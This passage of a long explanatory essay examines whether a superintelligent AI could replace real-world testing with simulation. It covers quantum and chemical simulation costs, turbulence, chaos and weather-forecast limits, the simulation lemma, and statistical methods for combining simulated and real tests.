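A statistically correct simulation can avoid this problem for ordinary chance events. A row of 300 coins also has 2³⁰⁰ possible results, but a program can toss simulated coins any number of times without listing every result. Amplitudes are harder to simulate because they can cancel. Two routes to the same outcome may each have a large amplitude and together give a probability of zero, and a program that follows one route at random will miss this. A commenter on Sokolsky's post wrote that the distribution of outcomes is far more achievable than a prediction of the one outcome that will occur. Another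 replied that no classical computer can efficiently calculate the distribution for quantum processes in general.

Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate every quantum system, but the circumstantial evidence is good. According to the same thread, anyone who could do so could run Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, and break much of the world's encryption. That would be worth a lot of money, and no one is known to have managed it.

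Some quantum systems can be much easier to simulate. The full list of amplitudes is necessary only when the particles are strongly entangled, meaning that one cannot describe them separately and then combine the descriptions. De Raedt and colleagues review methods that exploit weak entanglement. Tensor networks, for example, break a large state into small linked pieces. Researchers have used them on a Chinese supercomputer to calculate a small fraction of the amplitudes of systems of up to 100 qubits.

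### How chemists avoid the exact calculation

Chemists have the same problem with the electrons in a molecule. They usually choose an approximation based on the molecule's size and the accuracy they need, and rarely try to solve the equations exactly.

| Method | How the cost grows with the size of the system, *N* | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution for a chosen set of orbitals | Exponentially | Orbitals outside the set |
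| Coupled cluster, common high-accuracy version | *N*⁷ | Most effects that involve four or more electrons at once |
| Density functional theory | *N*³ | The exact effect of electrons on one another |
| Force fields | Roughly *N* | The electrons |

If a calculation takes an hour with each of the last three methods, then for a molecule ten times as large it takes ten hours with the force field, about six weeks with density functional theory, and more than a thousand years with coupled cluster. Programmers can reduce these powers for large molecules by ignoring the interaction of distant electrons, but the order of the methods stays the same.

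Coupled cluster starts from a simple picture in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. It then adds corrections for electrons that jump to new orbitals singly, in pairs, in threes and so on. The answer is exact if every level is included. The method works best when the simple picture is nearly right, and it can fail badly when several very different pictures are equally good.

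Density functional theory replaces the amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space, which is a function of only three coordinates however many electrons there are. A theorem guarantees that a formula called the exact functional gives the correct lowest energy from the density alone. Nobody has a usable form of it, so chemists use approximate functionals, and the answer can depend on which one they choose. Machine learning has begun to improve these approximations. Microsoft trained a functional called Skala, released in 2025, on a large set of computationally demanding, high-accuracy calculations. The aim was to reach similar accuracy for small molecules with the amount of computation density functional theory normally needs. Skala's accuracy on molecules unlike those in its training data is still unproven.

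Force fields treat atoms as balls joined by springs, with terms for electric charge and for the attraction and repulsion between atoms that are not bonded. They can simulate millions of atoms, but most cannot describe a chemical reaction, because the chemist decides in advance which atoms are bonded. Researchers now also train neural networks on results from density functional theory to predict the forces. These networks can allow bonds to break and are much faster than the original calculations, but they reproduce the errors of the functional used to generate their training data.

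A recent calculation on the FeMo-cofactor shows how far such methods can go. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon in nitrogenase, the enzyme some microbes use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Because the cluster has many unpaired electrons, researchers suggested that no classical computer could handle it, and it became a standard test problem for future quantum computers. The usual model needs 152 qubits, so a full list of amplitudes would have about 6 × 10⁴⁵ entries.

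Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's lowest energy on classical computers to within about one kilocalorie per mole. Chemists call this chemical accuracy, although an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier still changes the reaction's predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. Their main insight was that the cluster has many competing electron arrangements (78,750 by one simple count), but each of the important ones is fairly simple. The main task was therefore to rank the arrangements. They ran less demanding coupled-cluster calculations on hundreds of candidates and more demanding ones on the best, then checked the results with a tensor-network method whose errors have a different source.

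The result is an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy. The best energy from the tensor-network method, which is certain to be too high, is almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the final figure, which the team reached by extrapolation. Two independent extrapolations agree, which is good evidence but not proof. Nobody can check the figure in a laboratory either, because the model's total energy is not measurable. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the model leaves out much of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, both of which they then study separately.

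### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer could represent the amplitudes in the state of its own qubits instead of storing them as a list. Fifty particles would take about 50 qubits, plus extra qubits for correcting errors. If someone can prepare the particles' starting state, the machine can calculate how it changes over time, and the number of steps grows only moderately with the number of particles. The user cannot read out all the amplitudes at the end. Each run gives one outcome, with the right probability, so repeated runs have the same statistics as repeated real experiments.

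Finding a material's ground state, its lowest-energy state, is harder and in general QMA-hard. QMA is the class of problems for which a quantum computer could efficiently check an answer, given the right quantum state as evidence. The hardest problems in this class probably take exponential time even on a quantum computer, because finding that state can be far harder than checking it. Computing the exact functional of density functional theory is also QMA-hard, so machine learning is very unlikely to produce one that is both exact and fast for every system.

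If a material's ground state is that hard to compute, the material itself probably cannot reach it quickly either. It may never reach it, much as the atoms in window glass never settle into the lower-energy crystal. In that case, an engineer would need to simulate how the material formed, rather than find its ground state, to predict how a real piece of it behaves.

Quantum computers good enough for this work do not exist yet. De Raedt and colleagues note that some quantum processors have more than 50 qubits but make too many errors for long calculations. On one chip, a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers succeeded only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The 50-qubit version of that circuit has 1,001 gates, and if each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work in little more than a third of runs. Experiments have shown that error correction can suppress errors faster than the extra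 qubits add them, but De Raedt and colleagues think the hardware is only beginning that stage. For now, people use classical supercomputers to check quantum computers.

### Air flowing over a wing

Engineers can usually ignore quantum states, but they still cannot track every atom. A kilogram of aluminium contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, and describing them at 24.5 bits each would fill the memory of more than ten billion computers like JUPITER. Engineers therefore treat metal and air as continuous and divide them into a grid. A coarse grid may be enough for smooth flow, but turbulent flow breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller eddies, and an exact calculation needs a grid fine enough for the smallest.

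The size of the smallest eddies follows from a short argument. Let *U* be the speed of the air, *L* the size of the wing and ν the air's kinematic viscosity, a measure of how strongly it resists flowing. The largest eddies are about as big as *L*, and each kilogram of air in them passes energy down to smaller eddies at a rate of about ε = *U*³/*L*. Viscosity turns this energy into heat once the eddies have shrunk to a size of about η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4). Combining the two formulas gives

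*L*/η = (*UL*/ν)^(3/4).

The quantity in brackets is the Reynolds number, *Re*. The grid therefore needs about *Re*^(3/4) points in each direction, or *Re*^(9/4) in three dimensions.

An airliner's wing might be 6 metres from front to back and move at 250 metres per second through air with a viscosity of 4 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. Its Reynolds number is nearly 40 million, so the grid needs about 10¹⁷ points. With five 8-byte numbers at each point for the density, energy and motion of the air, the data would need about 700 times JUPITER's memory. Finer grids also require shorter time steps, about half a million of them for the air to cross the wing once, which takes a fortieth of a second in reality. At a thousand operations per point per step, an exascale computer running at full speed would need more than a year and a half to simulate this crossing.

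Simulating the wing takes a lot of computation, but the work grows more slowly than in the quantum case. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number multiplies the total work by about a thousand, whereas every ten extra particles multiply the list of amplitudes by about a thousand. If computers keep improving, they may one day be able to simulate the wing, but they will not be able to simulate the 300 particles.

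Meanwhile, aircraft designers use approximations that need less computing. Some calculate only the average flow and represent all the eddies with a formula fitted to experiments. Others use large-eddy simulation, which calculates the big eddies and uses a formula only for the small ones. The average-flow method needs relatively little computing and works well while the air follows the surface of the wing. It is much less reliable when the air separates from the wing, as it does in a stall, because the formulas were fitted to simpler flows.

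### Choosing designs that are easy to simulate

Sokolsky's computational complexity objection to simulation relied on problems that no known method solves both exactly and quickly. A commenter on his post replied that such results concern the worst case. No fast method works for every instance of a problem that is hard in this sense, but many instances may still be easy. The commenter argued that an AI could pick nanomachines that are easy to simulate, and that a working nanomachine would not need the enormous superpositions (states that combine many possibilities at once) that make quantum computers so hard to simulate.

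One commenter countered that people cannot predict the outcome of even relatively simple chemical interactions, and go to the laboratory to see what happens, because these interactions do involve superpositions of many states. A commenter elsewhere in the thread said researchers were reduced to trying chemicals more or less at random in the search for better catalysts for turning nitrogen into ammonia and for superconductors that work at room temperature. Someone who simulates materials professionally agreed that exact calculations were impossibly slow, but said the available approximations worked quite well for their various purposes.

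The defender of easy designs then gave the example of a carbon bond. If the energy needed to break it varies by 5 per cent for complicated quantum reasons, the machine can apply 10 per cent more than the usual amount, and its designer can ignore the reasons. Engineers have always dealt with uncertainty this way, and it needs only an adequate simulation. But it assumes that the extra energy won't break a neighbouring bond that should survive. Another comment pointed out that a nanomachine also has to work in surroundings that its designer did not choose and that may be much harder to predict than the machine.

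The nitrogen example has become less convincing since that exchange in 2022. The FeMo-cofactor calculation supports the reply about worst cases, and nobody had chosen that cluster for being easy. But Zhai and colleagues calculated only the cluster's resting state, before it starts to work on nitrogen. To design a better catalyst, a chemist would also need the energies of the later steps and the barriers between them.

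Room-temperature superconductors are a harder test for the strategy. The electrons in the known materials that superconduct at the highest temperatures under ordinary pressure interact so strongly that the standard approximations are unreliable. Physicists still disagree about how the effect arises. A designer who considered only easily simulated materials might miss the best candidates.

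## Chaos and the limits of measurement

Even a flawless program on a fast enough computer needs measurements of where everything starts and how fast it is moving, and no instrument is perfectly accurate. For many systems this hardly matters. If an engineer measures a toy train's speed with an error of 1 per cent, her forecast of how far it travels will also be wrong by 1 per cent. But in a chaotic system, a tiny error at the start keeps multiplying until the forecast is worthless.

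### How long a forecast lasts

Physicists call this behaviour sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Imagine two copies of a system that start a very small distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, then after a time *t* the distance between them is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀*e*^(λ*t*).

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which very small errors grow, and a positive value means chaos. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) define λ as the long-run average of (1/*t*) ln(δ(*t*)/δ₀) for a vanishingly small initial error δ₀.

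Now suppose the forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size Δ, and call the time this takes *T*. Then Δ = δ₀*e*^(λ*T*), and taking logarithms gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

An instrument a thousand times more accurate divides δ₀ by 1,000, which lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. By contrast, measuring the toy train's speed a thousand times more accurately would keep the forecast within a given distance of the truth for a thousand times as long.

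### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out an example in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 centimetres.

Let *b* be how far off-centre the ball's path is as it approaches a disk. The ball hits the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with *b* = *R* sin θ. A small error d*b* in the path therefore changes the angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least d*b*/*R*. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ. After crossing the gap, it is off course by at least 2*L*dθ, which is at least 2*L*/*R* times the original error, or 5 times with these measurements.

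Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk could miss it. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets us forecast about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate extends the forecast to about twelve.

Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out measurements finer than atomic precision, even in principle. The more precisely someone fixes an object's position, the less precisely they can fix its velocity. This limit is real, but for a pinball it is far smaller than an atom. The product of the two uncertainties must be at least ħ/2*m*, where *m* is the object's mass, and a steel pinball has a mass of about 80 grams. If it moves at a metre per second, the best compromise between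 position and velocity leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk. That error is ten million times smaller than an atom, but it would extend the forecast only from Heninger's twelve bounces to about 22. In any real machine, flaws in the disks and the random motion of their atoms would spoil the forecast much sooner.

Simulating the ball with quantum mechanics would not help. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, spreads at the same rate as the classical error until it covers the whole board. The program could then give only those probabilities, not the ball's actual position. Even a superintelligence therefore could not exactly simulate this simple game beyond a couple of dozen bounces.

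### Lorenz's stronger limit

According to the formula for *T*, a forecast could last as long as anyone liked if the starting error were small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suspected that some fluids are an exception. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid would, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random, however small their initial difference. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of research on turbulence, says that physicists and mathematicians have widely mistaken this behavior for the ordinary chaos described in Lorenz's more famous 1963 paper.

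Valadão and colleagues give a simple version of the argument, which they credit to Lilly. In the standard theory of turbulence, small eddies turn over faster than large ones, and an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long. An error in the smallest eddies spreads to eddies twice as wide in roughly one turnover, then to eddies twice as wide again, and so on. If the largest eddies take a day to turn over, the error reaches them and spoils the forecast after

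1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … days.

The total never exceeds 2.7 days, however many terms we add. If instruments captured every eddy down to a thousandth of the width of the largest, perfect knowledge of all the smaller ones could extend the forecast by only 40 minutes.

In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies below a certain size. For errors smaller than this, the ordinary formula for *T* applies again, but they grow so fast that better measurement gains almost nothing. In a wind of 10 metres per second, for example, eddies a kilometre wide turn over in about 100 seconds. Based on Valadão and colleagues' estimate of λ, the starting error would have to be about 10¹³⁷⁰⁰ times smaller to keep errors in this range for another 100 seconds. The random motion of air molecules makes that impossible. In the team's simulations of a simplified model of turbulence, two copies with identical starting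 conditions still drifted apart when their random molecular motion differed.

Nobody has proved that real fluids behave like this. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) reports that the idea had not been tested, even on a computer, for the full three-dimensional equations of fluid flow. The sum above is finite only because small eddies are so much faster. If eddies of every size took a day, each halving would add another day, and there would be no limit on how far ahead we could predict. Lorenz's model is open to criticism on this point. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy typical of ordinary turbulence. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also point to a tension between Lorenz's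 barrier and known mathematical results for two-dimensional flow.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

By the usual estimate, weather forecasts for particular days become useless after about two weeks. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability will decay but doesn't give the rate, so the two-week figure doesn't follow from it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

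Later estimates are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. They also cite studies in which researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost the same state, and the two runs kept diverging for 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

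It is also unclear how much the smallest eddies matter in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that errors in these large patterns may often be what limits regional forecasts. If so, better measurements of those patterns would help more than Lorenz's argument implies.

### Thirty-three days with GraphCast

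Vonich and Hakim tested how much further ahead GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network trained on decades of past weather, could forecast with better starting conditions. They took a starting state from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, ran GraphCast forward and compared its forecast with the later weather in ERA5. They then worked back through every six-hour step to calculate how each number in the starting state had affected the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, first matching two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

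They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. The error ten days ahead fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For a subset of 61 starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. Those forecasts kept some statistically significant skill for 33 days and met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could use this method, because it requires knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that starting conditions exist from which a forecast can stay accurate for a month. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in such data. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence suggests that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak.

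If the new starting conditions were simply closer to the truth, they should help other models too. Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. Its improvement peaked on day four, when its error fell by 21 per cent and GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. The test was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which could use only one of the two weather snapshots that GraphCast starts from and needed the data converted to a finer grid. But the gap suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes rather than making the starting conditions more accurate.

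*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of AI weather prediction, argues that the two-week limit applies only to forecasts of the atmosphere's full state, and that patterns in which errors grow slowly can be predictable for longer. It concedes that the 33-day result comes from GraphCast alone.

### Correcting the start or correcting the model

A second paper by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the 33-day result look weaker. This time they left the starting conditions alone and fitted a separate correction to GraphCast itself for each of 36 forecasts. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers cut the error at day ten by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting conditions did. When they adjusted both, the result was similar however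 they divided the correction between the two. A large improvement therefore cannot show whether the starting data or the model was at fault.

To separate the two, they tested changes to the starting conditions on Pangu-Weather as well, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they could change only GraphCast itself. Used alone, the accepted changes to the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without this check. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 percentage points to 10.

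Even the part that both models share may not be a real correction, since both learned from ERA5 and may have the same faults. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, the fit over ten days improved further, but they were also more likely to be fitting chance features of those ten days. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. A fair test would need independent observations, and preferably starting conditions found without knowing the outcome.

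### Weather models without the butterfly effect

Another reason to doubt that GraphCast can measure the atmosphere's limit is that it doesn't reproduce what meteorologists call the "real" butterfly effect, in which very small errors grow extremely fast at first, as they do in physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that this might not be a defect, because small-scale errors may have little influence on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere.

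Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn a smoother system than the real one. The team tested this on a set of equations in which eight slow variables, representing large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When networks of the same design were trained on all the variables at short intervals, small errors grew rapidly and the forecasts became about seven times worse.

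The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version's errors grow much more like those of a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss may instead come from having to run the one-hour version 24 times as often, since each run can add a new error.

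Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing make this practically impossible with the real equations, because tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet one network could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days earlier, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, so it had evidently learned something more reversible than the atmosphere.

Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts have a similar problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on a single five-day period in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM-ENS started with errors small enough to have much room to grow, and its errors did not grow as expected.

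GraphCast's skill at forecasting a month ahead is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. Still, GraphCast and similar models forecast large weather patterns at least as well as physics-based models, after training on about 40 years of data. An older estimate, based on searching the records for similar past weather, was that forecasting would require 10³⁰ years of data. For someone who needs next week's weather, a simulator can be more useful because it leaves out the small motions that make errors grow.

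### What chaos means for a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos prevents any intelligence from doing some things well. They say that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could not predict a chaotic system for long if it had to obey the laws of physics. Extra intelligence would therefore bring diminishing returns wherever success depended on such predictions. They think some human behaviour may be chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate.

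Critics accept the physics but reject the inference that limits on prediction also limit ability. In the pinball essay, Heninger wrote that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". But professional players do perform consistently well, as Heninger acknowledges. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, and keep it away from the disks, so the twelve-bounce limit has almost no effect on their scores.

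The critics also say that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either, yet they do. Chaos would stop a superintelligence from greatly outperforming people only if people had already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world. Heninger and Johnson do not show this, and they agree that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. Their argument rules out omniscience, as their title says, but it does not set a general limit on what a superintelligence could achieve.

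The critics' best examples come from feedback control. A controller measures a system, corrects it and measures again, so it only has to predict what will happen before the next correction. Suppose a camera can locate the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce, and a magnet can shift its path by a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, but the magnet could remove most of it on the way. The ball could keep bouncing between the disks for as long as the equipment worked. Sensitivity to small changes helps the controller, because a small push now makes a large difference later. Similar systems hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Some unstable systems can be controlled without measurements. A pendulum, for example, can stay balanced upside down if its pivot vibrates rapidly.

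A controller needs sensors and a way to act on the system in time, so it can't help forecast a system nobody can influence. But it can make a machine easier to simulate. A rocket with a guidance system corrects for gusts as it flies, so its designers don't have to predict each gust. They need to know how strong gusts can be and how quickly the engines can respond. Designers can also avoid chaos, as the pinball players do, for example by keeping the air flowing smoothly over a wing.

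When chaos is unavoidable, an engineer can often predict statistics instead of single outcomes, and the simulation then only has to be statistically correct. A lorry's average drag, for example, may be quite predictable even though nobody can say where each eddy behind it will be in a minute. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems and describe two kinds of exception. In some systems, the statistics change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. Near a stall, for instance, the air over a wing may stay attached or break away at the same angle, depending on how the wing reached that angle. An engineer who simulated only one starting condition could miss the stall.

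She could miss it in a wind tunnel for the same reason. Real tests of chaotic systems don't predict single outcomes either, because nobody can set up two runs exactly alike. Their remaining advantage is the one Lee pointed to with his rocket, that they include whatever a programmer would have left out.

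## How much error a simulator may have before real tests are needed

A simulator only has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand, so the first premise is too strong if it means that even a slight error makes real tests necessary. The US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* describes validation as checking whether a real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction. For some kinds of decision, mathematicians can work out how tight that tolerance has to be.

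### Small errors in a long plan

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, programs learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Researchers often train these programs on imperfect models of the world, so they need to know how far off a model's estimate of a plan's rewards can be. The simulation lemma is the basic result on this question.

Suppose a machine earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and follows a plan that specifies what to do in each state. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The plan's value is the expected total of these discounted rewards, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100, and the effective planning horizon is about 100 steps.

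For each state, the simulator gives the probabilities of the states that could come next. Add up the differences between these probabilities and the true ones, ignoring plus and minus signs. This total is called the L1 distance, and ε is the largest it can be for any state. If the simulator has the rewards right, its estimate of a plan's value is wrong by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is about 5 points out of a maximum of 100. With ε = 0.01, it is about 50 points, even though the simulator puts at least 99.5 per cent of the probability in the right place at every step.

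The formula multiplies three quantities: the share of probability the simulator misplaces at each step (up to ε/2), the number of steps (about 1/(1 − γ)), and the reward the machine can lose from each mistake, which may be all the future reward available (up to 1/(1 − γ)). The possible error therefore grows with the square of the number of steps the plan looks ahead. The maximum value grows only in proportion to that number, so if a plan looks ten times as far ahead, ε must be ten times smaller to keep the error below 5 per cent of the maximum value.

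The lemma is somewhat too pessimistic because it counts the loss of the same future rewards more than once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this. It gives a limit of 4.7 points for ε = 0.001 and 33 points for ε = 0.01, and proves that no lower limit is possible without extra assumptions. For example, a machine that never breaks in the simulator earns 1 at every step and has a value of 100. The real machine has an unmodelled fault that gives it a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking permanently at each step. This reduces its value to 67, and the difference of 33 points equals the limit for ε = 0.01.

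The maximum error in the simulator's estimate is much lower if the machine can recover from surprises. Suppose a heating system's controller measures the temperature at every step, so a wrong prediction never lowers its score by more than three points. With ε = 0.01, the estimate is then wrong by at most 1.5 points out of 100. Long plans need a nearly perfect simulator only when mistakes have lasting effects. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will require changing what people train simulators to get right, since the mathematical bound can't be tightened.

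### Why searching for the best design makes errors worse

Engineers usually use a simulator to compare many designs and choose the best, and an AI could compare millions. The chosen design is likely to be one that performs better in the simulator than it would in reality.

Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally good, and the simulator's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring design will look about 16 points better than it is. With ten designs, the overestimate is about 8 points, and with a million it is about 24. Searching more designs with the same simulator therefore inflates the winner's score more.

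Searching still helps if the designs differ in true quality. If that quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner among 1,000 will look about 36 points better than average but actually be about 29 points better. These figures assume that errors are random and very large ones are rare. A bug that adds 200 points to one design's score will make that design win regardless of its quality.

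Errors are often systematic too. If a simulator leaves out sloshing, a search for the lightest fuel tank will remove the baffles, because in that simulator they add weight and do nothing useful. The same omission would do no harm if engineers only used the simulator to check a tank that already had baffles.

Lobel and Parr also give a limit on the loss from choosing the plan with the highest simulated value. The simulator might underrate the best plan and overrate a worse one, so the chosen plan can be worse than the best one by up to twice the error for a single plan. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the difference could be as much as 66 points.

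For simulators that learn from data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that measures the simulator's error only in the situations where the data were collected. This version needs an extra term for how far the new plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. Searching for something much better than existing designs will usually make this term larger.

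The obvious remedy is to build the winning design and test it. If the simulator is good enough to narrow 1,000 designs to ten, engineers still need real tests, but they can test ten prototypes instead of 1,000.

### Combining simulated tests with real ones

Statisticians can calculate how many real tests a simulator saves when the aim is to measure an average. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how far a new drone flies on average in all the weather it will meet. It could make 1,000 test flights, or it could simulate a million flights, make a few real ones in randomly chosen weather, and simulate each real flight in the same conditions. If the real flights average 2 kilometres shorter than their simulated versions, the manufacturer subtracts 2 kilometres from the average of the million simulated flights.

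This correction is the basis of prediction-powered inference, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used to test robots. An older technique, control variates, also allows for a simulator that exaggerates or understates the differences between flights. Its estimate of the real average is

*R* + β(*M* − *S*),

where *R* is the average of the *n* real flights, *S* is the simulator's average for those same flights, and *M* is its average over all conditions. Setting β to 1 gives the simple correction above. If simulated flights cost nothing, the manufacturer can run enough of them to know *M* almost exactly.

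The uncertainty then depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the real and simulated distances. The variance of the estimate is

(σ_R² − 2βρσ_Rσ_S + β²σ_S²) / *n*.

The variance is smallest when β = ρσ_R/σ_S, which gives σ_R²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. Without a simulator, it would be σ_R²/*n*. The simulator therefore cuts the number of real flights needed for a given precision to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the number needed without it.

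A manufacturer that would need 1,000 flights without a simulator needs 190 when the correlation ρ is 0.9, about 20 when it is 0.99, and none when it is 1. At one flight a day, testing drops from nearly three years to about six months at 0.9 and three weeks at 0.99. In this setting, the first premise is right that removing every test requires a perfect simulator, but an imperfect one can still make testing 50 times faster.

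Even a correlation of 1 with reality doesn't require a perfect simulator, since a program that doubles every distance would have one. But the manufacturer would have to know that the program doubles distances, and if nobody knew already, finding out would take one or two real flights.

The manufacturer also has to measure ρ with real flights. Suppose it makes 20 paired flights and finds a correlation of 0.99. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.974 to 0.996, so the manufacturer might need as few as 8 flights or as many as 51. If the drone didn't crash in any of the 20 flights, the manufacturer also learns very little about whether the simulator can predict crashes, and the true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

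In practice, the savings can be smaller than the formula suggests. At a ρ of 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of about half, but Badithela and colleagues saved just over a quarter of their robot trials. Their method sets β to 1 and, unlike control variates, guarantees the stated confidence level even for small samples. When they checked a control-variate method with one simulator in place of reality, its intervals could miss the true average more often as the number of simulated runs grew.

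### Correcting a simulator outside the range of the tests

The correlation and the correction apply only to the conditions in which engineers measured them. New technology often has to work in untested conditions, so engineers also need to know how the simulator's error changes between conditions.

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan treated this error as something to estimate along with the simulator's unknown settings. They called it the model discrepancy, and a recent review, *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), describes their framework as perhaps the most widely cited of its kind. In its simplest form,

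measurement = simulator(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + noise.

Here *x* stands for conditions that the engineers can choose, such as temperature, and θ for constants they can't measure directly, such as the friction inside a joint. The discrepancy δ(*x*) is the error that remains even when θ has its best value. Kennedy and O'Hagan assumed that δ changes smoothly, so engineers can use tests at 100 and 120 degrees to estimate the simulator's error at 110. If they have no tests near 500 degrees, their estimate of δ there depends mostly on what they assumed before taking any measurements.

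It is also hard to tell a wrong θ from missing physics. Suppose a tank's support stretches by 21 millimetres under a load of 10 tonnes. The metal could stretch 2.1 millimetres per tonne, with the simulator otherwise right, or it could stretch 2 millimetres per tonne, with a loose bolt that the simulator leaves out adding 1 millimetre by slipping once. Both explanations fit the measurement, but at 100 tonnes the stretch would be 210 millimetres under the first and 201 under the second.

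For this reason, *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for finding θ but more robust for predicting how the real system will respond. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found in 2014 that the only way to reduce the bias in θ was to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. The difficulty is worse if nobody can measure the quantity of interest, because engineers then have no way to test a discrepancy model for it, as *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out.

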